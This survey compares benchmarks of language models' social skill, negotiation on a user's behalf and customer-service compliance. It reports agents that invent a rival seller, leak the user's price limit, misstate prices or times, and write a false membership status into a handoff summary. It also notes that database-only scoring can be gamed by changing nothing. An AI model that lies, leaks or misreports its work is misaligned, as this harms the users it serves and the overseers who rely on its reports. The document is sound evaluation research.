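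An experiment could separate the two explanations by having the model make predictions as well as choices. In one session, the model would play the character as before. In another, it would read the same scene as an outsider and predict which option leads to the successful ending. Suppose an unkind line is the winning one at 100 turning points, and the model plays it at 40 of them. If it also predicts the winning line only about 40 times, it mostly fails because it can't identify that line. If it predicts the winning line 85 times, it can usually identify the line but often doesn't play it.

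The results of the two sessions may be hard to separate, since a model that avoids an unkind line might also underrate its chance of working. It would help to write a second version of the stories that keeps the unkind line but gives it a decent purpose, such as lying to a kidnapper about where a hostage is hiding. A model that avoids harming people should choose the line much more often in this version, while one that can't recognise why the lie would work should still fail to choose it.

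The answer matters because the remedies differ. A model that can't tell when kindness will fail could serve a user poorly against a dishonest seller. But if a model understands how to manipulate someone and declines to do it, a developer may want to keep that behaviour, even though it lowers the outcome score.

### What fixed options leave out

Fixed options have advantages over open-ended ratings of conversations, because nobody has to decide whether a character half-reached a goal, and the other characters respond to a given line the same way every time. The order of the options can still affect a model's choice, so Jinfeng Zhou and colleagues shuffled them three times and took the majority choice.

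Recent evidence makes those advantages look more valuable. In *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared pairs of responses to social situations. For each pair, they could judge either response better, both good or both poor. The models agreed with human experts on only 43% to 45% of 152 comparisons, while individual human annotators agreed with the experts on 84%.

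But *SOCIALEVAL* still relies on human judgment, because the writers decided in advance how everyone would react. In Ming Qin's story, threatening to call a teacher gets him beaten, but another writer might have had the bullies run away. The outcome score therefore partly measures how well a player guesses the reactions the writer chose. Reviewers checked whether each plot was plausible and agreed 95% of the time, which helps, but a plausible reaction isn't always the most likely one.

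A fixed answer key is also easy to game. Jinfeng Zhou and colleagues have published the stories, so later models may have seen the answers in training. Models can also take a shortcut on the ability questions by picking the option that sounds most like the question. The researchers found that, on questions it got wrong, Llama-3.1-8B paid more attention to options that resembled the question in meaning, while people looked for the part of an option that made it wrong.

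The most serious objection is that choosing a line is easier than thinking of one. A buyer who would never think to ask about a bicycle's worn tyres might still recognise that as a good question when it appears in a list. Wang and colleagues similarly criticise multiple-choice tests for reducing social situations to static choices.

Jinfeng Zhou and colleagues anticipated this and compared the models' choices with lines the models wrote. They gave five models the story up to a turning point and asked for the character's next line, collecting 100 lines per model in each language. Human annotators judged whether each line meant roughly the same as one of the writers' options, and it did in 67% of the Chinese cases and 60% of the English ones. When there was a matching option, the model chose it about 80% of the time in the test itself.

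This is decent evidence that the choices reflect what models would tend to say, since picking between two options at random would give about 50%. However, in a third or more of cases, a model would have said something the story didn't allow for. The writing also wasn't completely free, because the model had to use one of the 32 abilities and match a given length, both of which would push its line towards the prepared ones. The comparison also didn't test whether the models' own lines would have worked, or how the models would have handled an unexpected reply.

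### Understanding a message and answering it

A test in which models write their own replies shows a different gap between knowing and doing. *SI-Bench* (Huang, Zhao and Gao, 2025) contains 2,221 real conversations from a Chinese social networking app. Each ends with a message that is hard to answer, such as a sarcastic remark, a vague hint, a rejection or a question that tests the other person's commitment. The model must reply on the user's behalf.

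"Process" in *SI-Bench* means written reasoning about the situation. Before replying, the model explains the other person's motivation, its cause and their emotional attitude, then states its own intention and strategy. Huang and colleagues treat the reply as the outcome, but nobody answers it, so its score can't measure whether the model reached a goal. The score measures how skilfully the model handled one message, which makes it a second process score.

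Three annotators rated the reasoning and replies of eight models on 312 of the conversations, giving each part 0, 5 or 10. A graduate student with a background in psychology served as the human expert and did the same task as the models. The table averages the scores for the three parts on understanding the other person and for the two parts on planning a response. Its reply scores are for replies written without the reasoning steps.

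| | Understanding | Planning | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.4 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 8.0 | 7.1 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 6.3 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro Character | 3.3 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Human expert | 6.0 | 7.4 | 6.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored well above the expert on understanding, about the same on planning and lower on the reply. Doubao 1.5 Pro Character was by far the worst at reasoning about the other person, yet it wrote better replies than GPT-4o. A developer who chose between those two models by their reasoning scores would therefore pick the one that writes worse replies.

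The models' lead over the expert is less impressive than it sounds. Huang and colleagues found that the models wrote longer and more detailed reasoning than the expert. Their scale gives 5 to an analysis that is correct but superficial and 10 to one with deep insight, so someone who understands a message at a glance and writes a short note will lose points. The study also used only one expert, and another might have done much better or worse.

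The reply score is also biased, in this case toward assertive replies. A safe and fluent reply gets 5 if it is passive or defensive, and a reply gets 10 only if it actively steers the conversation and conveys "social value and personal charisma". That standard may suit the flirtatious sparring on a social app, but it would be a strange way to judge replies meant to comfort a grieving friend.

Huang and colleagues also found that writing out the reasoning first tended to make replies worse. When annotators compared each model's two replies, they preferred the one with reasoning in only 31% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. In one example, a model that had planned to shift the topic did so too literally, while its direct reply changed the mood more naturally. The expert's reply score also fell with reasoning, from 6.4 to 6.1. But the two measures disagreed for GPT-4o, whose average reply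 score rose from 4.5 to 5.1 with reasoning even though annotators slightly preferred its direct replies.

### What newer models change

People are probably no longer better than models at recognising good behaviour. *NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 137 social situations, each with three possible responses. The models had to rank the responses from best to worst and got credit only if the whole order was right. They averaged 75.1%, compared with 70.4% for 14 people.

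The exception was communication, where the models averaged 43% and people 52%. This category has only 12 questions, so that is a difference of about one question. The two models with the best overall scores did worst in this category, and Claude Opus 4.7, which had the lowest overall score, did best.

One mistake bears on the models' preference for kind behaviour. A question about a first meeting included the absurd option of bowing at 180 degrees. About 71% of people ranked the bow last, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked it second in all three attempts. GPT-5.5's explanation described the bow as polite. The models were only ranking the options and had no moral reason to avoid putting the bow last, so they seem to have overrated politeness through poor judgment. This single question is a small piece of evidence for inability.

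Writing a good response still seems harder for models than understanding the situation. In *Social Arena*, 15 models wrote down what the characters were thinking and then wrote the next line, and human annotators compared the results. Wang and colleagues grouped the annotators' comments by theme, found that six of the ten most common themes were about behaviour, and concluded that the bottleneck "lies in acting, not understanding". But annotators may comment more on behaviour because they notice it more, and each model wrote only a single turn.

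Results from robotics point the other way. *LUDIUS* (2026) tests models on everyday interactions between people and robots, and its top scorers include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Success depended more on a model's reasoning than on how well it executed the task. Across six models, the pass rate was 87% for recalling past information but only 66% for working out what another person knows or believes. Executing a task with a robot is probably quite different from finding the right words, so these results don't directly contradict *Social Arena*. But they suggest that even the newest models still misread people fairly often, which may cause some of their bad replies.

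## Bargaining for a user: value won and diligence shown

When two sides haggle over a price, arithmetic can score the outcome, with no need for a judge's opinion or a scripted ending. The calculation starts from each side's reservation price, the worst price it would accept. For the bicycle, these are the limits of $300 for the buyer and $200 for the seller. The prices between them make up the zone of possible agreement. The width of the zone, here $100, is the surplus that the two sides divide, and the buyer's surplus share is the fraction it wins:

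surplus share = (buyer's limit − deal price) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

In version A, the buyer pays $230 and scores (300 − 230) / (300 − 200) = 0.70, and the seller gets the other 0.30. A deal at the buyer's limit scores 0, and benchmarks usually give the same score when there is no deal. If the seller's limit is above the buyer's, there is nothing to divide and the buyer should walk away, so a benchmark has to score those cases separately.

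The table also shows how much each buyer gained compared with accepting the seller's first price, assuming the seller opened at $290 in A and B, as in C.

| Version | Price | Surplus share | Gain over the first price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest bargaining) | $230 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| B (invented rival) | $210 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| C (accepts a high first price) | $290 | 0.10 | 0 |
| D (accepts a low first price) | $220 | 0.80 | 0 |

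Surplus share does not show the lie in B or the luck in D. How the seller feels about the deal also has to be measured separately.

### Where the scale starts

Subtracting the first price removes the seller's generosity from D's score without anyone having to read the conversation. But B still comes first, and D now scores 0 even if the buyer had good reason to accept.

The comparison with the first price is still useful, because a surplus share means little without it. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), models run a simulated business for a year and buy from suppliers. A model that accepts every opening quote scores 0.50. The 18 models tested scored between 0.596 (Kimi K2.6) and 0.811 (Claude Opus 4.7). Kimi K2.6 therefore won only 19% of what was left to win after the first quote, while Opus 4.7 won 62%.

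Researchers also choose different end points for the scale. For games based on Craigslist adverts, *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* uses the buyer's target price and the advertised price instead of the two private limits. In one game, the advertised price was $275, the target was $209 and the buyer paid $190. The formula gives 85/66, or about 1.29, but the scoring rule caps the score at 1, so this buyer, who beat the target by $19, scores the same as one who only reached it.

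### Microsoft's two tasks

Microsoft Research released *SocialReasoning-Bench* in May 2026 as a blog post with open-source code. The benchmark adds a process score to separate luck from skill. The tested model acts for a user in one of two tasks.

In the calendar task, the model manages the user's calendar for one day and receives a meeting request. It has the user's preference for each time slot, scored from 0 to 1. The person requesting the meeting has exactly opposite preferences. The zone of possible agreement is the set of slots that are free on both calendars, and it always contains at least three slots that the user values differently. The first slot requested always clashes with something on the user's calendar.

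In the marketplace task, the model buys one product. The buyer and seller each have a private price limit, and the seller always opens above the buyer's limit, so a buyer that accepts the first price wins nothing.

The counterpart makes the first proposal in both tasks, and the two sides have at most ten rounds. Microsoft Research used Gemini 3 Flash with medium reasoning as the counterpart throughout, so that differences in scores would reflect the tested models.

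In the marketplace, the outcome score, called outcome optimality, is the surplus share. The calendar version applies the same calculation to the user's preferences instead of money. Suppose the user rates three slots when everyone is free at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. Booking the 0.6 slot scores (0.6 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or about 0.63.

### Scoring conduct against a reference policy

The process score, called due diligence, measures bargaining skill, not courtesy. At each decision, a fixed program computes what a reasonable agent would do. This reference policy gathers relevant information before acting, opens with a position that favours the user, and concedes only after exhausting better options. The score is the fraction of the model's decisions that match the policy's.

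Suppose the policy for the bicycle is to look up similar bicycles, open low, and then refuse the seller's next two prices. A buyer that skips the research but does the rest matches three of the four decisions and scores 0.75. Buyers C and D both accept immediately without looking anything up. Both score 0 although their surplus shares differ by 0.70, so this score separates luck from skill, which surplus share can't do.

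Microsoft Research sorts episodes into four types by dividing each score at 0.5. The bicycle versions would probably fit like this:

| | Diligence below 0.5 | Diligence 0.5 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome 0.5 or higher** | Lucky (D) | Robust (A and B) |
| **Outcome below 0.5** | Negligent (C) | Ineffective |

Version B belongs with the robust episodes because the policy, as Microsoft Research describes it, compares actions. A counter-offer can still be the recommended action when the negotiator invents a rival seller. A negotiator that lies can therefore get the best classification, so a developer who wants honest negotiators needs another check.

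A buyer that rightly accepted $220 at once would also lose diligence points for not making a counter-offer.

It isn't entirely clear how the software calculates diligence. Microsoft's documentation page *Running benchmarks* describes a model judge that evaluates every task on completion, privacy, outcome and diligence. By default, the model under test is also the judge. The judge might only translate messages into actions for the program to compare, but its mistakes would still affect the score. There may be no technical paper that settles this, since *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), which introduces SovereignNegotiation-Bench, cites only the blog post and the code for the software.

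### Completed tasks and poor deals

Microsoft Research tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models booked nearly every meeting and closed nearly every sale, but all four won almost none of the surplus in the marketplace. They would have received nearly full marks on a benchmark that counted completed sales.

The models did better with calendars, where each was robust in more than half of the tasks, with GPT-4.1 at 63% and Gemini 3 Flash at 90%. Microsoft Research also reports that calendar outcomes averaged below the midpoint, which is hard to reconcile with the figure for Gemini 3 Flash. If 90% of its outcomes were 0.5 or higher, its average was at least 0.45, and could be below 0.5 only if nearly all of those outcomes were at or just above 0.5. The two results may come from different prompts.

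GPT-4.1's calendar episodes illustrate the categories. In a robust episode, it proposed the user's favourite slot, refused a slot that clashed, then held out for the second favourite. In another episode, it started with the favourite but gave in early and got a poor result. In a negligent episode, it accepted the first request without checking the calendar and double-booked the user.

In the marketplace, GPT-4.1 was negligent in 95% of tasks. The other three models were ineffective in roughly 90%, meaning they bargained diligently by the policy's standard but still got a bad price.

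Telling the models to consult every source and push for the best result helped somewhat. GPT-5.4's outcome score rose by 0.21 in the calendar task and 0.12 in the marketplace, while GPT-4.1's barely changed. These instructions closely resemble the reference policy, so a higher diligence score under them could mean only that the model followed the prompt. The higher outcome score is better evidence because the user got more.

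Microsoft Research also used counterparts that tried to manipulate the models into revealing private information, accepting a worse deal or skipping their checks. Some counterparts followed hand-written tactics, and others used odd strategies that a model had drawn from Wikipedia, according to Microsoft's *Generating data*. In the calendar task, the three models other than Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely refused to deal with these counterparts and got substantially worse outcomes. They refused more often in the marketplace. When they did bargain there, their outcomes were about as bad as against ordinary sellers, but that isn't evidence that they resisted manipulation, because their scores were already near zero and could hardly fall further.

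### Why diligent buyers won so little

The models may lack bargaining skill that the diligence score does not measure, the seller may have been too hard to beat, or the reference policy may be a poor guide to bargaining over prices.

The results of the same or similar models in other studies are hard to reconcile with a general lack of skill. Three months later, members of the same Microsoft team adapted the marketplace task in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, keeping the formula for surplus share. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models as both buyers and sellers against a programmed counterpart.

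| Surplus share | Microsoft Research, May | *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, August | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | near 0 | 0.80 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | near 0 | not tested | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 0.99 | 0.61 |

GPT-4.1 won almost none of the surplus in the earlier evaluation and four-fifths of it in the later one. The later evaluation used three opponents, but it is unclear whether they or some other change made the difference. A user who saw only one of these scores would get a very misleading idea of the model's ability.

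The results for Gemini 3 Flash also suggest that the setup contributed to the buyer's losses. The model played the buyer with more reasoning than it had as the seller, and the buyer still lost almost everything, so a cleverer opponent can't explain the result. The buyer's position or instructions may have been worse, or the model may be much better at selling than at buying.

Another reason for suspicion is that stronger and weaker models did equally badly. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which tested models as buyers and sellers of consumer goods, bargaining results correlated at 0.93 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. An outcome score that doesn't distinguish GPT-4.1 from GPT-5.4 has probably hit its floor.

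Still, poor tactics can produce very low scores. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* scored only 0.17 in the adapted marketplace. Its first offers averaged 96% of the most it could pay, and 62% of its opening messages revealed that limit or its budget. After training, its first offers averaged 36% of its limit, almost none of its opening messages revealed either figure, and it scored 0.84.

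The diligence score could easily miss this kind of leak. A buyer might look up prices, open low and refuse every bad offer, as the policy recommends, but still tell the seller it can pay up to $300. Microsoft's software measures leaks separately, so anyone rerunning the benchmark could check whether the diligent buyers gave away their limits.

The score also weights every decision equally. A bicycle buyer could match the policy in nine decisions, then accept $300 in the tenth when the policy would have held out. Its diligence would be 0.9 and its surplus share 0.

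The policy may suit scheduling better than negotiating a price. Microsoft's generated calendars have between two and ten free slots by default, so a model that works down the user's list will soon reach a time the other side can make. A price can take hundreds of values, and a seller can refuse an offer it would be willing to accept. If the buyer raises its offer a little after each refusal, the seller can push the price up just by refusing.

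The setup probably explains most of the near-zero scores, since GPT-4.1 did much better in the adapted version. The evidence on the reference policy is weaker, because Microsoft Research doesn't report how well the policy itself does as the buyer. If it won little against the same seller, following it closely would not show skill, and it would be unfair to call the models that did so "ineffective".

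### Testing the test first

Liu did run this kind of check, giving the negotiations in SovereignNegotiation-Bench to simple programs before testing any models. A careful program that shared useful evidence, kept secrets and asked the user for approval when necessary succeeded in 92% of scenarios and won an average of 0.70 of the surplus available to a faithful agent. A stubborn program that never conceded succeeded in 13%, because the counterpart nearly always walked away. The tasks were therefore solvable, and an agent couldn't do well on them just by refusing to concede.

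Liu then made the careful program add one sentence stating the user's limit, and its surplus fell from 0.70 to 0.00. The size of the drop depends on the counterpart, which Liu had programmed to offer exactly the stated limit. Liu points out that today's models often fail to exploit such information, so the same mistake would usually reduce the surplus by less against them.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated the best possible play against their programmed counterpart. The program decides every price and every acceptance, and GPT-5.2 only puts its decisions into words. Since the researchers know all of the program's rules, they can work backwards from the last round to find the best move in each position. GPT-5.4 won 59% of what this best play would have won, and Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest surplus share at 0.69, won 76%. Programs that conceded a fixed percentage in each round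 won between 0.27 and 0.39 of the surplus.

Knowing the best result also helps to locate the problem. Zhang and colleagues had models play the same episodes with different amounts of help. In one condition, the model received the correct probabilities for the counterpart's limit, urgency and attitude, given the conversation so far. In another, it received the true values. The shortfall then splits into three parts:

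total gap = inference + uncertainty + control

Suppose best play wins 0.90 and a model wins 0.50 unaided, 0.55 when given the probabilities and 0.75 when given the true values. Poor inference from the conversation accounts for 0.05 of the gap, and uncertainty about the counterpart's true situation accounts for 0.20. The remaining 0.15 is a failure of control, meaning the model had all the relevant information and still played badly. For Claude Opus 4.6, the actual split was 18% inference, 53% uncertainty and 29% control. For the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, control made up 98% of the gap.

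This method measures skill without prescribing steps, so a model isn't penalised for reaching a good price by an unusual route. But "best" means best against this particular program, and nobody can calculate what is best against a human seller.

All 13 models won less against the programmed counterpart when its messages gave honest clues to its attitude than when they gave none. The loss ranged from 0.009 to 0.063 of the surplus. An average price would not reveal this weakness. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure made them play erratically.

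### More than one counterpart

A fixed counterpart makes models easy to compare, but the results may not hold against other counterparts. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), each of five models plays both buyer and seller against all five, including itself, for 25 pairings. That design would show whether Gemini 3 Flash is an unusually hard seller. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes tests of a trained buyer against stronger sellers than those it faced in training, and against sellers with hostile personalities.

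The counterpart sometimes matters less than it does in the table of GPT scores. In *E-Commerce Bench*, average scores differed by 0.051 across six types of supplier but by 0.204 across models. Still, a model's rank could shift by up to 13 places depending on the supplier. A developer choosing between two models with similar averages would benefit from testing them on the kind of supplier they will face.

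### Leaks, broken instructions and lies

A model can also get a good price while failing to follow the user's wishes. Liu checked whether 17 models stayed within the user's limit, got approval when they needed it and kept private information private. Of the 13,755 agreements they reached, 48% broke at least one of these duties. In 29% of the agreements that did, the user still did better than their limit, so the price alone would have made them look successful.

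One model asked an internet provider for a $165 credit but added that its client wouldn't settle for less than $145. The provider gave exactly $145. The model kept to the limit but made the mistake of revealing it. Of the 17 models, 16 revealed the limit more often than they agreed to a deal below it.

Checks like these can reward a model for saying or agreeing to very little. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) therefore counts refusals of legitimate requests as well as leaks. A program searches the conversation for each private fact under all its listed names, and two model judges look for harm to the user. Liu tried that paper's protective instructions on one model and found fewer breaches, but the share of negotiations ending in agreement fell from 59% to 26%, and the overall success rate fell by 7 percentage points.

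None of this would catch the invented rival in version B. Liu's main score covers duties to the user, and his reported results leave out false claims to the counterpart, which would need a model judge. *PieArena* (2026) does rate deception. Its judges don't know which model they are rating, and its researchers compared the judges' ratings with those of human annotators. It reports deception, arithmetic accuracy and whether a model refuses deals worse than its best alternative, all separately from the negotiation result. Gemini 2.5 Flash got middling negotiation results with only 12% accuracy in its calculations, which the negotiation results alone would not reveal.

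### Who is on the other side

Microsoft Research acknowledges that it scores models the same way whoever the counterpart is, although pushing a senior executive too hard over a meeting time could damage a valuable relationship. Each task is also a single encounter, so a model can't gain or lose from its reputation.

This affects the calendar scores directly. According to Microsoft's guide to its data, the people requesting meetings include the user's boss, clients, colleagues and strangers. The formula is the same for all of them. Many users would give their boss the free slot she prefers without arguing, but an assistant that does so after checking the calendar would get a poor outcome score and lose diligence points for conceding early.

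## Customer service: the right end state and the right procedure

People can disagree about whether an assistant should push the boss for a better meeting time. They usually have less to disagree about in customer service, because the company's rules determine which customers get a refund. A program can check the outcome in the company's database afterwards. The rules also cover how an agent should handle a request, so a process score can measure compliance with them instead of someone's idea of good manners.

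### Comparing databases

Most of this work builds on *τ-bench*, a test developed at the company Sierra (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). A language model plays a customer with hidden instructions. The agent under test has the business's written rules, talks to the customer, and uses software tools to look up and change records. The test has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline.

In one task, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the agent can do only the return or only the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more, but she also wants to know how much each would save. The correct result is that the agent returns the bottle, refunds her credit card, and exchanges nothing. The agent scores 1 if the final database matches that result exactly and its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Otherwise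 it scores 0.

The program checks nothing else in the conversation, so the score is quick to compute and needs no judge. Yao and colleagues acknowledged that an agent could break the shop's rules by filing the return without asking the customer to confirm it, and still score 1.

They also tested GPT-4o without the written rules. Its success rate fell only from 61.2% to 56.8% in the shop, compared with a fall from 33.2% to 10.8% at the airline. This suggests that the shop score depends little on the rules, and that an agent could use common sense to pass most of the shop tasks that it could pass with them.

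### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Yao and colleagues ran each task several times, because the wording of the conversation varies from one trial to the next. They report two measures:

- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds.
- pass^k is the chance that all k trials succeed.

If an agent succeeds in c of n trials of a task, the estimates for that task are as follows, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n:

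pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose an agent succeeds in three of four trials. The four trials form six possible pairs. Every pair includes at least one success, so pass@2 is 1. Only three pairs consist of two successes, so pass^2 is 0.5. The benchmark's figure is the average over all tasks.

Pass@k suits coding because a programmer can generate several solutions and keep the one that works. A customer gets one conversation, and a company wants it to go well for every customer, which is closer to pass^k. GPT-4o solved over 60% of shop tasks in a single trial but under 25% in all eight trials. If each task had the same 61% chance of success, only about 2% would have succeeded eight times in a row. GPT-4o must have been very reliable on some tasks and poor on others, which the average success rate does not show.

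### Auditing the procedure

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) of the travel-technology company Amadeus rescored τ-bench conversations with a method they call Procedure-Aware Evaluation. The method divides an agent's actions into reads (looking something up), writes (changing a record) and messages to the customer, then checks them against each other and against the rules.

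In an invented example, a customer wants to return a $54 water bottle and get the money back on her card. She asks how long the refund takes and whether she needs the original box, and says she doesn't want to be transferred to anyone else. Under the shop's rules, the agent must describe the return and get a yes before filing it, refunds take up to seven days, and customers don't need the box.

A good agent looks up the order, tells her she will get $54 on her card within seven days, and says she can throw away the box. It waits for her to agree, files the return and tells her it has done so. This conversation passes all six checks below. The last column gives one change for each check that would make the conversation fail it.

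| Check | What has to match | A change that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions and the rules | It files the return before she says yes |
| Policy faithfulness | What it says about the rules and the actual rules | It says refunds take two days |
| Execution consistency | What it says it did and the log of its actions | It says it has emailed her a label but has sent nothing |
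| Data faithfulness | The facts it states and the records | It says she will get $64 |
| Intent adherence | Its conduct and her stated wishes | It files the return, then transfers her anyway |
| Question fulfilment | Her questions and its answers | It never mentions the box |

Cao and colleagues call the first four checks procedural integrity and the last two interaction quality. None of the six changes affects the database, which still shows a $54 return to her card. τ-bench would give the agent full marks each time, unless the task listed $54 as a required answer and the agent never stated it.

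Every check gives 1 or 0, and the final score is a product:

gated score = task success × policy compliance × policy faithfulness × execution consistency × data faithfulness × intent adherence × question fulfilment

The good conversation scores 1, and any single change brings the score to 0. Cao and colleagues use the term "corrupt success" for an episode that reaches the correct end state but fails a check. This kind of scoring rule, where one failure sets the whole score to zero, is called a gate. With an average, five passed checks could make up for a wrong refund amount. But the gate penalises forgetting about the box as much as inventing the amount, and Cao and colleagues suggest that a later version could weight violations by their risk.

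### What remains after the gate

The researchers tested three models, with four trials of each task. Each cell shows the ordinary score first and the gated score second.

| | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, success rate | 0.79 → 0.58 | 0.61 → 0.27 | 0.68 → 0.16 |
| Shop, pass^4 | 0.58 → 0.24 | 0.31 → 0.04 | 0.46 → 0.03 |
| Airline, success rate | 0.60 → 0.44 | 0.48 → 0.30 | 0.40 → 0.09 |
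| Airline, pass^4 | 0.44 → 0.18 | 0.28 → 0.06 | 0.18 → 0.02 |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the setting. GPT-5 had the lowest share in both settings, and Mistral-Large-3 had the highest. In the shop, the gate reversed the order of the two weaker models. A retailer that chose between them by success rate would have picked Mistral-Large-3, even though about three-quarters of its successes broke at least one requirement. No model followed the full procedure in all four trials on more than 24% of tasks.

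The tone scores would not have helped a manager choose between the models or tell which agent was making up prices. All three models scored a perfect 1.00 on tone in both settings, while their scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.91 for policy compliance and from 0.45 to 0.99 for data faithfulness. The tone check only covers whether the messages are professional and not dismissive, so a finer scale might have found some differences.

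### Some corrupt successes

In one airline conversation, Kimi-K2-Thinking moved a customer to the correct flight but told him it left at 5 p.m., when the record listed 11 p.m. The agent scored 1 because the booking was right, but the customer would have reached the airport six hours early. Cao and colleagues report that the model had converted the time correctly in its private reasoning, so someone auditing only the reasoning would have missed the error.

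GPT-5 looked up a customer who said she was a Gold member and found that she had a regular membership. When she asked for more compensation, it transferred her to a human agent and wrote in the summary that she was a Gold member. The expected result was an unchanged database, so GPT-5 got full marks. The harm would come later, if the human agent trusted the summary.

The case against Mistral-Large-3 is worse, though one of the accusations is probably wrong. A customer agreed to pay $69 to upgrade his ticket, and the agent charged him $209. That is a serious violation, and it is enough to make the episode corrupt. Cao and colleagues also say that the agent made up the original price of $131, because the recorded payment was $161. But the new price was $340, exactly $209 more than $131, so the original fare probably was $131 and the other $30 paid for something like insurance.

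In another episode, Mistral-Large-3 offered to upgrade three passengers for an extra $474. It had mistakenly used the price for one passenger ($1,197) instead of the price for all three ($3,591). The customer said yes, and the conversation ended with no upgrade. The agent scored 1 because the correct response was to change nothing. An agent could therefore game a database comparison by never changing anything. It would pass every task where the right answer is to refuse, whatever it told the customer, as long as the task didn't require it to give particular information.

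### How far to trust the judge

The six checks rely on a model judge. Cao and colleagues used GPT-5, which received the rules, the correct answer for the task and the whole conversation. They tested its verdicts in three ways:

- A program looked for actions that the task didn't call for. It confirmed 60 of 67 flags for unnecessary actions and 155 of 171 for forbidden ones.
- People checked a random sample of 150 other verdicts and confirmed 134.
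- The researchers read all 131 airline episodes that the judge had marked as corrupt successes and agreed about 124 of them.

The judge was therefore right in 89% to 95% of the cases in each group. Each model had 200 airline episodes (four trials of 50 tasks), so reversing its two or three false alarms would raise its gated success rate by only 1 to 1.5 percentage points.

Checking flags can't show how many violations the judge missed, however. Estimating that would require reading a sample of the conversations it passed. For a newer benchmark, *CXBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an expert read 120 customer-service conversations and compared the expert's verdicts with those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Their percentages imply that GPT-5.6 Sol caught 83 of the 93 conversations with a violation, and that the expert failed ten of the 33 it passed. The researchers had used the same conversations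 to improve this judge, so it may do worse on new ones. If GPT-5 missed violations at a similar rate, the gated scores above are too high.

GPT-5 was also judging its own conversations. If it was lenient towards itself, it would have missed violations, and nobody measured how many were missed. Leniency probably doesn't explain its whole lead, since GPT-5 also had the highest ungated success rates, which involve no judge. But the size of its lead on the integrity checks is uncertain. Trying a second judge is an easy precaution. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra as the judge, the verdicts agreed on 92% of conversations and the order of the models stayed the same. A judge from another company would have been a better test of favouritism.

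### When a judge knows the rules

Other research makes model judges look much less reliable. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, recorded 2,160 conversations on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Two people, one of them Im, labelled 120 of the conversations, and 11 of these contained a database change that the rules forbade. A small judge, GPT-4.1 mini, passed all 11, with or without the rules. The conversations tended to end politely, and most of the judge's mistakes were passing conversations that should have failed.

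Without the rules, GPT-5.6 Sol passed six of the 11 faulty conversations. With the rules it caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that people considered correct in every respect. So many false failures are hard to reconcile with Cao and colleagues' result, in which they confirmed about 94% of flagged episodes.

The two studies' different definitions of compliance may be part of the explanation. Im's annotators counted a conversation as compliant if its final state obeyed the rules, even if the agent made and corrected a mistake along the way. A judge that objected to the mistake would be wrong by this standard, but Cao and colleagues would count it as right. Cao and colleagues' judge also had the correct answer for each task and had to look for particular types of error, while Im's gave a single verdict.

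People find this hard too. After a meeting to agree on a standard for compliance, Im's two annotators gave the same answer 74% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.31. The database comparison agreed with the final human labels on 82% of conversations about whether the agent had handled the task correctly, but on only 65% about compliance. Answering "compliant" every time would have scored 69%. (These percentages are weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations.)

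The database comparison did catch all 11 forbidden changes, though, as did a simple program that checked only whether the task called for a change and whether the agent had made one. For this kind of violation, an outcome check is better than a model judge and much cheaper to run. A judge is more useful for violations that leave the database in the correct state, such as a false statement about the rules.

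### When the benchmark is wrong

Some of the apparent failures and successes come from τ-bench itself. In one airline task, Sophia Taylor has a family emergency and wants to cancel a ticket that the rules don't allow her to cancel or change. GPT-5 refused, then found her a new flight for $186, which the rules allow. The model playing her agreed but ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 couldn't make the booking.

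GPT-5 scored 1 because the database hadn't changed. If the conversation had lasted one more turn, it would have made a legitimate booking and scored 0. The task lists two correct results, not cancelling the ticket and not changing it, and the new booking would have satisfied both. But the comparison with the expected database penalises any change. GPT-5's one real mistake in this conversation was trying to transfer Sophia after she had refused.

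The same fault can count unfairly against an agent. The customer who accepted the mistaken $474 upgrade ended the conversation in the same message. Cao and colleagues list the missing upgrade among the agent's violations. The agent was responsible for the wrong price, but it had no turn left to make the upgrade.

*When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) notes that small ambiguities in the rules or in the expected database can change whether a τ-bench run counts as a success. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that models playing customers are unreliable substitutes for real people. Real customers might notice a wrong price more often, or get annoyed and leave. Either would change the outcome score as well as the conduct.

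### Successors to τ-bench

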